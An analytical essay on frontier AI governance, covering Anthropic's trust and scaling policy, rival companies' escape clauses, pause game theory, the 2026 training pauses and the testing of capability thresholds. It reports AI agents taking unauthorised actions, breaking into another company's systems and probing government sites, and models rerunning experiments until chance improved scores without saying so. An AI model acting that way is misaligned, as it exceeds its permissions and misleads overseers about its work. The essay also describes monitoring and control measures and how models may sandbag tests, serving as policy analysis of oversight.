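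The trust therefore probably has some power, but outsiders can't judge how secure that power is without the full amendment rules. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing those rules and saying who holds the votes that count. There is also no public record of the trust forcing the company to do something costly, which might mean it has never needed to or has never tried.

### Checkable milestones and the capability they miss

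Anthropic's milestones could be verified without a panel of experts because they depended on dates and on investments, which leave records. The board still had to determine that the company had raised $6 billion, and directors elected by shareholders had some reason to delay, since shareholders would then lose their majority. But the May 2027 date limited what they could gain by delaying. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI similarly agreed that research rights would end when AGI was verified or in 2030, whichever came first. The original AGI clause had no known backstop date.

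Neither of Anthropic's milestones measures what a model can do. The company reasoned that a young firm works best with simple governance but needs more checks as it matures and affects society more. Money raised is a rough proxy for that effect, because training leading models is expensive. With a cheaper training method, though, a company might build a dangerous model long before it had raised $6 billion.

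This matters less than it would if the trigger blocked releases. If the trust gained its seats a year before Anthropic built anything dangerous, the company would lose little, because directors can still allow harmless models to be released. A rule that blocked every release once Anthropic reached $6 billion would have held up harmless models too.

The milestones also take effect only once. When Anthropic trains a model that might help someone make a weapon, the trust gains no further control. How the company handles the model depends on its Responsible Scaling Policy and on how the directors use their authority.

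Triggers based on dates or sums of money are well suited to putting an overseer in place, with directors, information and staff, while the models are still fairly harmless. The agreement can then use a capability test to decide what happens to a particular model. Revenue shares and licences should not depend on that test, so that nobody makes or loses billions of dollars on the result.

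## Anthropic's pause promise and other company safety policies

Anthropic's trustees help choose its directors, but its Responsible Scaling Policy governs what happens when a model may have become dangerous. From 2023, the policy contained the best-known trigger in AI, a promise to pause development and release if a model was about to cross a capability threshold and the matching safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused training anyway, mostly for reasons no policy had specified in advance.

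### The original policy

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, matched capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet tell which safeguards such models would need. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless measures were in place to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

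The policy led to safeguards at least once. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models, although it wasn't certain that they had crossed the threshold. These safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says that the policy led it to develop the classifiers and that some other companies now use similar ones.

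But the company also loosened the policy as its models improved. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The revised policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, which the company had been unable to estimate with confidence. The first version automatically required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own, while the revised version required only more testing and faster preparation.

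In May 2025, the month ASL-3 first took effect, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, not from the few employees who could steal one. That may well be right, but unlike a borrower who wants to loosen a loan covenant, Anthropic didn't need an outsider's consent to make the change.

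Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold was roughly the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It published a report on the risk anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy and kept only a much higher one.

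### What binds Anthropic now

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that the company didn't lower any safeguard already in place. The changes affected its promises for later models. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with the one in force since July 2026.

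| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What if safeguards aren't ready at a threshold? | Pause development and release | No general duty to pause, though the company may choose to |
| Which safeguards apply against chemical and biological weapons? | ASL-3, then higher levels | ASL-3 or better, whatever rivals do |
| What about theft of a model by foreign states? | Stronger security at higher thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry |
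| What does the company publish? | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| What about future safeguards? | Levels to be defined later | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |

A Risk Report covers the dangers of Anthropic's released models and some internal ones, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve it and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

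The current policy has one exception, which is its closest thing to a control-shifting trigger. If the argument that rivals already pose similar risks plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a model, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The trigger therefore depends on which argument the two executives use, and they can keep the decision for themselves by relying on a different one.

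Anthropic must also get an outside review when a report on a "highly capable" model leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request a review at any time, and it has to approve the reviewers. About once a year, another outside party checks whether the company followed its procedures.

"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If training becomes nine times as effective in a normal year, it would become 81 times as effective (9 × 9) in a year of doubled progress.

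Version 3.4 clarified that only the overall pace of progress counts on the second route. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI tools bring it back to that rate, a model doesn't cross the threshold this way, even though half of the progress now depends on AI. The company chose this rule because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, and a constant pace is weak evidence of that. It has changed this definition twice since February and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

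The commitments in Anthropic's scaling policy are voluntary, and the company meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the scaling policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to give advance notice. It has revised the policy eight times since 2023, and four of those revisions came in the five months after version 3.0.

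### The exit in the old promise

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through two versions. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under the looser 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then also press the American government to act.

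The first version of the clause would probably never have applied, but the second could have applied whenever a capable rival was less careful, which is fairly common in a competitive industry. In both versions, Anthropic itself decided whether the condition had been met.

Other companies have similar escape clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, allowed it to relax safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions would make it difficult for OpenAI to relax its safeguards quietly, although the company would again decide for itself whether it had met them.

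An internal advisory group reviews changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. More changes may be coming. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for the safety documents it thinks developers should be required to have before continuing the most advanced training.

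Google DeepMind's framework was looser. In the February 2025 revision, the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. It set no standard of proof for deciding that others had fallen short, and it can amend the framework without anyone else's consent.

These clauses existed before Anthropic dropped its promise, so all three companies had already made restraint depend on their rivals. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if others were careless, but under its rewritten policy it starts with weaker ones and will add to them if others are careful or if it is clearly ahead.

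### Does pausing alone backfire?

Anthropic mainly defends the change by arguing that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses development to improve its safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that paused loses influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of protection against theft by states "currently not possible".

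Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real. *The Voluntary Brake* calls the argument serious but argues that it proves less than it appears to. One reason to agree is that a short pause sets a developer back less than a long one. A developer three months ahead loses about half its lead by stopping for six weeks, and all of it by stopping for a year. The argument is much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a limited one, so Anthropic could have promised to pause for up to two months at a threshold and then reconsider.

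The argument also assumes that the pausing company is more careful than its rivals. Any developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none will pause.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talent and customers and so push other companies to copy them. He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into a race for capability as well as safety, and that its best practices are still far from adequate. If he is right, losing the lead would harm the public less than Anthropic thinks.

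Williams and Freund object instead that if only joint action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it was in early 2026. Amodei has since published proposals for legislation.

### A game between two developers

A simple game shows what solving the problem would require. Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. The payoffs are invented, and each pair lists A's first.

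| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 8 from restraint and 10 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 4 from racing. A is better off racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 4 each, when they could have had 8 each if both had restrained themselves.

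Fear can have the same result even when nobody wants to take advantage. Suppose racing alone were worth only 7, perhaps because the winner would also suffer if its hurried model caused a disaster. A would then prefer restraint if B chose it too. But A gets nothing if it restrains itself and B races, so it will restrain itself only if it thinks B is at least 80 percent likely to do the same.

Under the original payoffs, each developer could instead sign a promise that binds it only if the other signs too. If A signs and B doesn't, A's promise has no effect, so A races and gets 4, as it would have without signing. If both sign, both are bound and A gets 8. Signing can help A and can't hurt it, so both signing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own choice. It is also an equilibrium for neither to sign, because one signature alone has no effect. The developers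 may therefore need someone to bring them together.

This works only if the promise really binds. After both have signed, A could race in secret and get 10. Let *d* be the chance that B finds out early enough to start racing too, which would leave A with 4. On average, cheating is then worth

10 − 6*d*

to A. Honesty is worth 8, so cheating doesn't pay if *d* is at least one third. If winning the race alone were worth 20, *d* would have to be at least three quarters. The more decisive the advantage from the next model, the better the monitoring has to be.

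The monitoring also has to avoid false accusations. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that two honest developers wrongly conclude that one of them is cheating and start racing. Honesty is then worth only 7.2, and *d* must be at least 47 percent.

Anthropic's current policy contains two conditional promises to delay, both of which apply only to highly capable models:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
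- If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match their level of protection and delay until it does.

A third clause promises a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard when the cost is similar, but not necessarily a delay.

Neither promise covers a close race with one careless rival, the situation that worries people most. The first promise may also rarely apply. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

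The second promise also differs from the one in the game because it depends on what competitors are already doing, not on what they have bound themselves to do. If A and B both adopted it while racing, each could wait for evidence of the other's restraint, and they could race forever without breaking their policies. A better version would take effect for both on the same day, once an outsider confirmed that both had signed.

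This gets harder as more companies are involved, because one holdout releases everyone from the commitment. If each of five rivals is independently 90 percent likely to satisfy the condition, the chance that all of them do is 59 percent. An agreement could instead take effect once the few leading developers had signed, as long as the others were too far behind to catch up during a delay.

The developers would also need a promise they could verify. Large training runs take place in large data centres, so an inspector with access to a company's computing records could probably tell whether one was under way. Judging whether a rival has made a "strong argument" for safety is much harder, because experts may disagree even when they have all the evidence. A promise to stop training for a fixed time is therefore easier to enforce than a promise to be equally safe. Anthropic has begun working with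 evaluators who have much the same access as its own employees. If its rivals accepted similar evaluators, the companies could confirm to one another that they had paused without revealing how they train their models.

Competition law may also be an obstacle, since it often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. That is probably why Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together.

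### The incentive not to declare a crossing

The second argument for dropping the promise is that it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. If crossing a threshold might force the company to stop, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it will want to find that it hasn't.

Suppose a developer that fails to declare a real crossing would eventually lose 100 units through damage and lost reputation. If it would lose 20 units by declaring one, it is better off declaring whenever the chance of a real crossing is above 20 percent, but if it would lose 80, the chance has to be above 80 percent. Two equally honest developers, one facing each loss, would therefore make opposite decisions if the same test results put the chance at 50 percent.

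Anthropic's record fits this reasoning, although it includes only two cases. The company could meet the ASL-3 requirements, and it activated those safeguards while still unsure that they were necessary. For AI R&D-4, the next steps were less clear, and the company concluded, despite growing doubt, that its model had not crossed the threshold. That conclusion may have been correct.

Quick tests of biological knowledge now do little to resolve this doubt, because Anthropic's models pass most of them. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

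The incentive problem is probably real, but dropping the pause gives up a lot to solve it. Anthropic now has less reason to hide that a model has crossed a threshold, because admitting it has fewer consequences. Letting an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold would have reduced the bias and kept the pause. Anthropic also still has some reason to avoid declaring a model highly capable, since doing so can lead to an outside review and puts the two promises to delay into effect. It still makes that decision itself and writes the definition.

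### What the critics fear

Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about version 3.0. They worried most that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public criticism and perhaps action from regulators, while a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and justifies the release anyway will attract less attention.

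A pause would also have warned other companies and governments about the danger. They might have acted on the warning, because a company that gives up revenue over a model it thinks is dangerous is more convincing than one that only says the model is dangerous.

The change also damaged trust. Many people had understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. They now know that Anthropic could drop its old commitments, so they have less reason to believe the new ones. Other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, could weaken their promises too without copying its Risk Reports.

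Even so, Williams and Freund came to a more favourable view. They saw three options for a company that couldn't meet its own standards: pause and fall behind, use the escape clause and play down the risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third because they thought being honest was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow. They also valued the reports on internal models, which no other leading company published in a structured way. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and they thought it could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

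This verdict depends partly on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. Within months, the company had paused some of its training, though no promise required it to. This shows that a short pause was less of a burden than the debate in February suggested, and that a company may stop without a written commitment. It is weaker evidence about a long pause, which would have been a much greater burden.

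### What companies stopped for in 2026

The table lists the main pauses and delays at Anthropic and OpenAI between August and November 2026.

| Announced | What stopped | Main reason | Written threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 18 August, OpenAI | Some work on Astra, then some training for two weeks | Possible Critical cyber capability, and a break-in at another company | Partly |
| About 1 September, Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two security incidents | No |
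| September, OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, for about 11 days | Agents' unexpected activity on government websites | No |
| September, OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Internal standards, not a public threshold |
| 30 November, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A decision to raise its standards | No |
| 30 November, Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research, for 14 days | A new experimental rule | Yes, but based on time |

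OpenAI's decision on 7 August to pause some work on its upcoming Astra model is the clearest example of a company acting on a capability threshold. OpenAI acted without proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, saying only that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). The 2025 Preparedness Framework called for a halt to development at that level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

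The wider pause of 18 August is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes it to the preliminary evidence about Astra and to an internal test in which several OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The break-in had nothing to do with a capability threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether either reason would have been enough alone. The pause was also short, as OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

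Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes both companies' pauses and notes that each was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. They had commercial reasons both to look careful and to avoid falling behind. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had just signed a letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow AI development.

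OpenAI paused again on 20 September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Later that month, it abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) reports that internal researchers found serious risks during testing. Reuters reported that the model fell short of OpenAI's alignment standards. The company seems to have set some kind of standard in advance, but nobody outside the company could have checked the result against it.

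Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November to January because it wanted better security and alignment first, not in response to an incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety projects. No condition in the Responsible Scaling Policy appears to have required this. Anthropic set the higher standard itself, and a company that can choose to delay can also choose how long to delay.

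Most of these decisions were therefore judgments the companies made at the time. They may have been good judgments, since a rule written in 2023 would probably not have mentioned agents probing government websites, and people who could see the facts were able to respond. But rivals could not have relied on these pauses when planning their own, because nobody knew beforehand when the pauses would start or end. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

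After the incidents, the companies wrote some new triggers that depend on what a model does, not on how capable it is. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pauses the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time. In November, it added stricter measures. It now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. Staff can also order a halt that takes effect within 35 seconds.

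A connection to the internet is easy to verify, like a missed loan payment. But the trigger fires only after the model has started to do something wrong, so a dangerous model that behaves well in training won't set it off. OpenAI also runs the monitoring and decides when to restart, so the company keeps control.

Anthropic waits 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The wait doesn't depend on measuring the model's capability, so the company has nothing to gain by playing down a test score. It could still avoid the wait by describing a new model as an update to an old one, so an outsider would most need to check how the rule defines "new".

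## Testing whether an AI capability threshold has been crossed

A capability threshold is harder to apply than a 14-day wait, because somebody has to decide, yes or no, whether an AI system meets a description like "serious help with a biological weapon."

### From a threat to a verdict

For biological weapons, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Experts describe a threat, such as a person with modest resources and little training who uses a model to make a weapon.
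2. They work out which ability the model would need. It might have to guide that person through the whole process and add something to what textbooks and search engines already offer.
3. Testers choose stand-ins for this ability, such as biology questions, written plans or laboratory work with harmless organisms.
4. The developer sets a pass mark, preferably below the level it considers dangerous, to leave a safety margin.
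5. Named people look at the results and decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

A mistake in the second step invalidates every later step. For example, Anthropic aims its ASL-3 safeguards at help with long, end-to-end weapons work, and doesn't try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. A quiz on such facts would measure the wrong ability, because a model could get full marks and still be little use to a terrorist.

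The fourth step depends on how much uncertainty the parties will accept. Suppose, in a hypothetical test, that 16 novices with a model and 16 with only a search engine plan a harmless procedure that resembles a dangerous one. The group with the model gets 50 percent of the steps right on average and the other group gets 20 percent, a ratio of 2.5. Experts think the danger begins at a ratio of 4, and the developer has set its threshold at 3.

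The result is below both the mark of 3 and the danger level of 4. But if individual scores typically vary by 20 percentage points, the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from 1.5 to 4.2, so the test doesn't show whether the model is over or under the mark. A rule that requires safeguards only when testers have shown that a model is over the mark would not require them here, but a rule that requires them unless testers have shown that the model is under the mark would. With four times as many novices, the same averages would give a range of about 1.9 to 3.3. That rules out the danger level but not the mark, so the second rule would still require safeguards.

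The formula for loan covenants helps the parties choose the threshold, but they also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. When trials are small, that decision can matter more than where the threshold is set.

### The precaution of May 2025

Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for a model unless the company had determined that it was far enough below a capability threshold. Anthropic made that determination for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but warned that its next models might need more protection. It could not make the same determination for Claude Opus 4. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said at the time that in internal tests Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons.

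Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards, which it could remove or adjust if later tests showed the model was below the threshold.

This precaution had fairly minor drawbacks. Anthropic had begun preparing the safeguards before it had a model that required them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The classifiers moderately increased computing costs and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but Anthropic could have removed them if they had proved unnecessary.

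A precautionary rule is harder to maintain when it triggers a pause. If models keep improving and the tests don't, testers will eventually be unable to rule out the ability in any new model. Filters can stay on indefinitely, but a pause that no test result could end would amount to a ban. The parties could avoid this by agreeing in advance what evidence would end the pause, including evidence about safeguards.

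The safeguards need testing too. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. During that time, even a correct decision about the threshold would not have provided all the intended protection.

### How the setup changes the score

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3 percent with the standard setup. Mowshowitz reported that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that ARC Prize, which runs the test, had verified the perfect score. If an agreement had set a threshold of 85 percent on this test, the model would have crossed it only with the adapted setup.

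The setup is the software and instructions around a model, which determine what it sees, which tools it can use and how it keeps track of its work. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous, but scores on tests that do can also depend on the setup. When two setups give different scores, the higher one usually matters more for a safety threshold, because people who want to misuse a model will look for the setup that works best. The exception is when the higher score comes from an adaptation that helps only with the puzzles in one test.

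The number of attempts can matter just as much. A model that completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Whether one success is enough depends on the threat. Someone trying to break into a computer system may be able to keep trying for hours, but a novice mixing chemicals may be killed by an early mistake.

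A rule that relies on a score should settle at least the following before anyone runs the test.

| Setting | What can go wrong | What the rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The developer uses a setup that holds the model back | The best setup either side can find |
| Budget | The model runs out of time or computing power on tasks it could finish | A fixed sum and time limit per task, close to what a real attacker could afford |
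| Attempts | Each side counts successes differently | A fixed number, and whether one success counts |
| Model version | Testers examine an early version and the developer releases a stronger one | The version meant for use, with a new test after further training |
| Date | The test comes too late, or its answers have reached the training data | A deadline, and questions newer than the training data |
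| Scoring | An automatic marker accepts poor work | A written method, with experts checking a sample |

The last row matters even for computer code, which is easier to grade than most work. In a study included in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that AI agents wrote and that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. An overseer who relied on the automatic score would have overestimated how useful the agents were.

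A rule that fixed every detail of the test would go out of date as better tools appear. One compromise is to let the testing laboratory add tools or time without the developer's consent, but remove them only if the developer agrees. A model may also perform below its ability when tested.

### Has the pace of AI research doubled?

The threshold for automated AI research is harder to test than the one for biological weapons. Anthropic's policy describes the research threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. To apply this, someone has to choose a measure of progress, compare its current growth rate with its rate in those years, and decide whether AI caused any acceleration.

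Ordinary tests are becoming less useful. According to the same commentary on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning its models do so well that the scores no longer distinguish them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR also could not put an upper limit on its ability from the tasks alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and partly because of a little extra evidence from Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

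Researchers have therefore tried other approaches, and three measures from 2026 could lead to three different verdicts.

#### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

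The company's speedup depends on more than Claude's share of the work. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the other 74 percent at their old pace, the same work would take 74 percent of the time, making the company about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). On these assumptions, Claude would have to do half of the work to double the pace. The real speedup could be higher, because Claude also speeds up tasks that people lead, or lower, because some of the tasks it leads may be ones nobody would otherwise have done.

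Anthropic believed in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Other estimates are higher. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about four times for Claude Mythos Preview and about two times in its own survey work, but notes that both figures were reported with strong cautions. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that coding agents alone have probably made individual researchers more than twice as productive, because Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Even if he is right, research progress may not double, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

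Anthropic also has reasons to want a high figure and reasons to want a low one. A high figure may impress investors, but critics can use it against the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin did so and Amodei replied that such work was ordinary business.

#### Falling pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The model's loss measures how poorly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural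 logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and by about 17 percent a year after it.

On this measure, the pace has much more than doubled. But the data start in 2022, not 2018, cover only one company, and don't show whether AI did the research. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. That would produce the same bend in the curve with no help from AI, and the published data can't rule out this explanation.

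Loss also doesn't capture the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two broader measures of capability, the ECI and MCI, show no matching break in trend. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use extra output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

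This disagreement matters because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to base a trigger on loss. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to pass each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes loss as one good candidate for tracking progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve too. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as a basis for limits. A developer close to a limit on loss alone could leave pretraining as it was and put all its effort into reinforcement learning, making its models more capable without setting off the trigger.

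#### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI directly tested models' ability to do AI research. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics processors, without internet access, and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It then compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

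Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when training times were similar. Sol would therefore have crossed a 25 percent threshold under the first calculation but not the second. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Both models had also rerun nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention it. Epoch found the problem because people checked the work. The 26 percent figure rests on models' ratings, which is a reason to be careful with it.

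Newer models scored better, but they had probably learned about the human technique in training. GPT-6 Astra searched the code it was given for the technique's name. Such a test therefore quickly becomes unreliable, and Epoch needs a new invention for each generation of models. The result also depends on a single invention, although *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* supports it. In that study, agents worked for six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

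#### Why the verdicts differ

| Measure | Who produced it | What it measures | Has AI doubled the pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude led 26% of research and development work | Anthropic, with ratings from its own models | Who leads the work | Probably not, though a share can't settle it |
| Loss fell seven times faster | METR, from OpenAI's data | How quickly base models improve at prediction | The pace more than doubled, but AI may not be the cause |
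| At most 15% of a human invention's gain, after adjusting for time | Epoch AI | Whether a model can do original research alone | No sign that it could do so alone |

All three findings can be true at once. Models that can't invent a good training method may still do a quarter of the work at one company, while another company's progress speeds up because of delayed human research. The findings conflict only when someone uses each one to decide whether a model has crossed the same threshold.

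Anthropic's definition makes such arguments likely because the threshold can be crossed in two ways. Epoch's test is evidence about whether a model could replace researchers, and loss is evidence about the pace of progress. The share of work Claude leads is relevant to both questions but isn't enough to answer either. The parties to an agreement could choose one measure of pace in advance, open an inquiry if the pace doubles by that measure, and give evaluators a fixed time to find out whether AI caused the doubling. If the evaluators couldn't tell by the deadline, the parties would apply the rule on the burden of proof.

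### What METR could confirm

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about risk. Its October 2026 review was about misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

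That makes the agreement temporary. The main reason for calling the risk low is the models' limited capability, which is what a capability threshold is supposed to monitor. That reason will disappear as the models improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards remain as good as before. An overseer should give a finding like this an expiry date, or let it lapse when the next model arrives.

The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a more dangerous situation, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

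In November, METR examined automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under the burden of proof that Anthropic accepted in 2025, a plausible crossing would have required stronger safeguards. But METR had no power to declare that the threshold had been crossed, so its judgment didn't trigger anything by itself.

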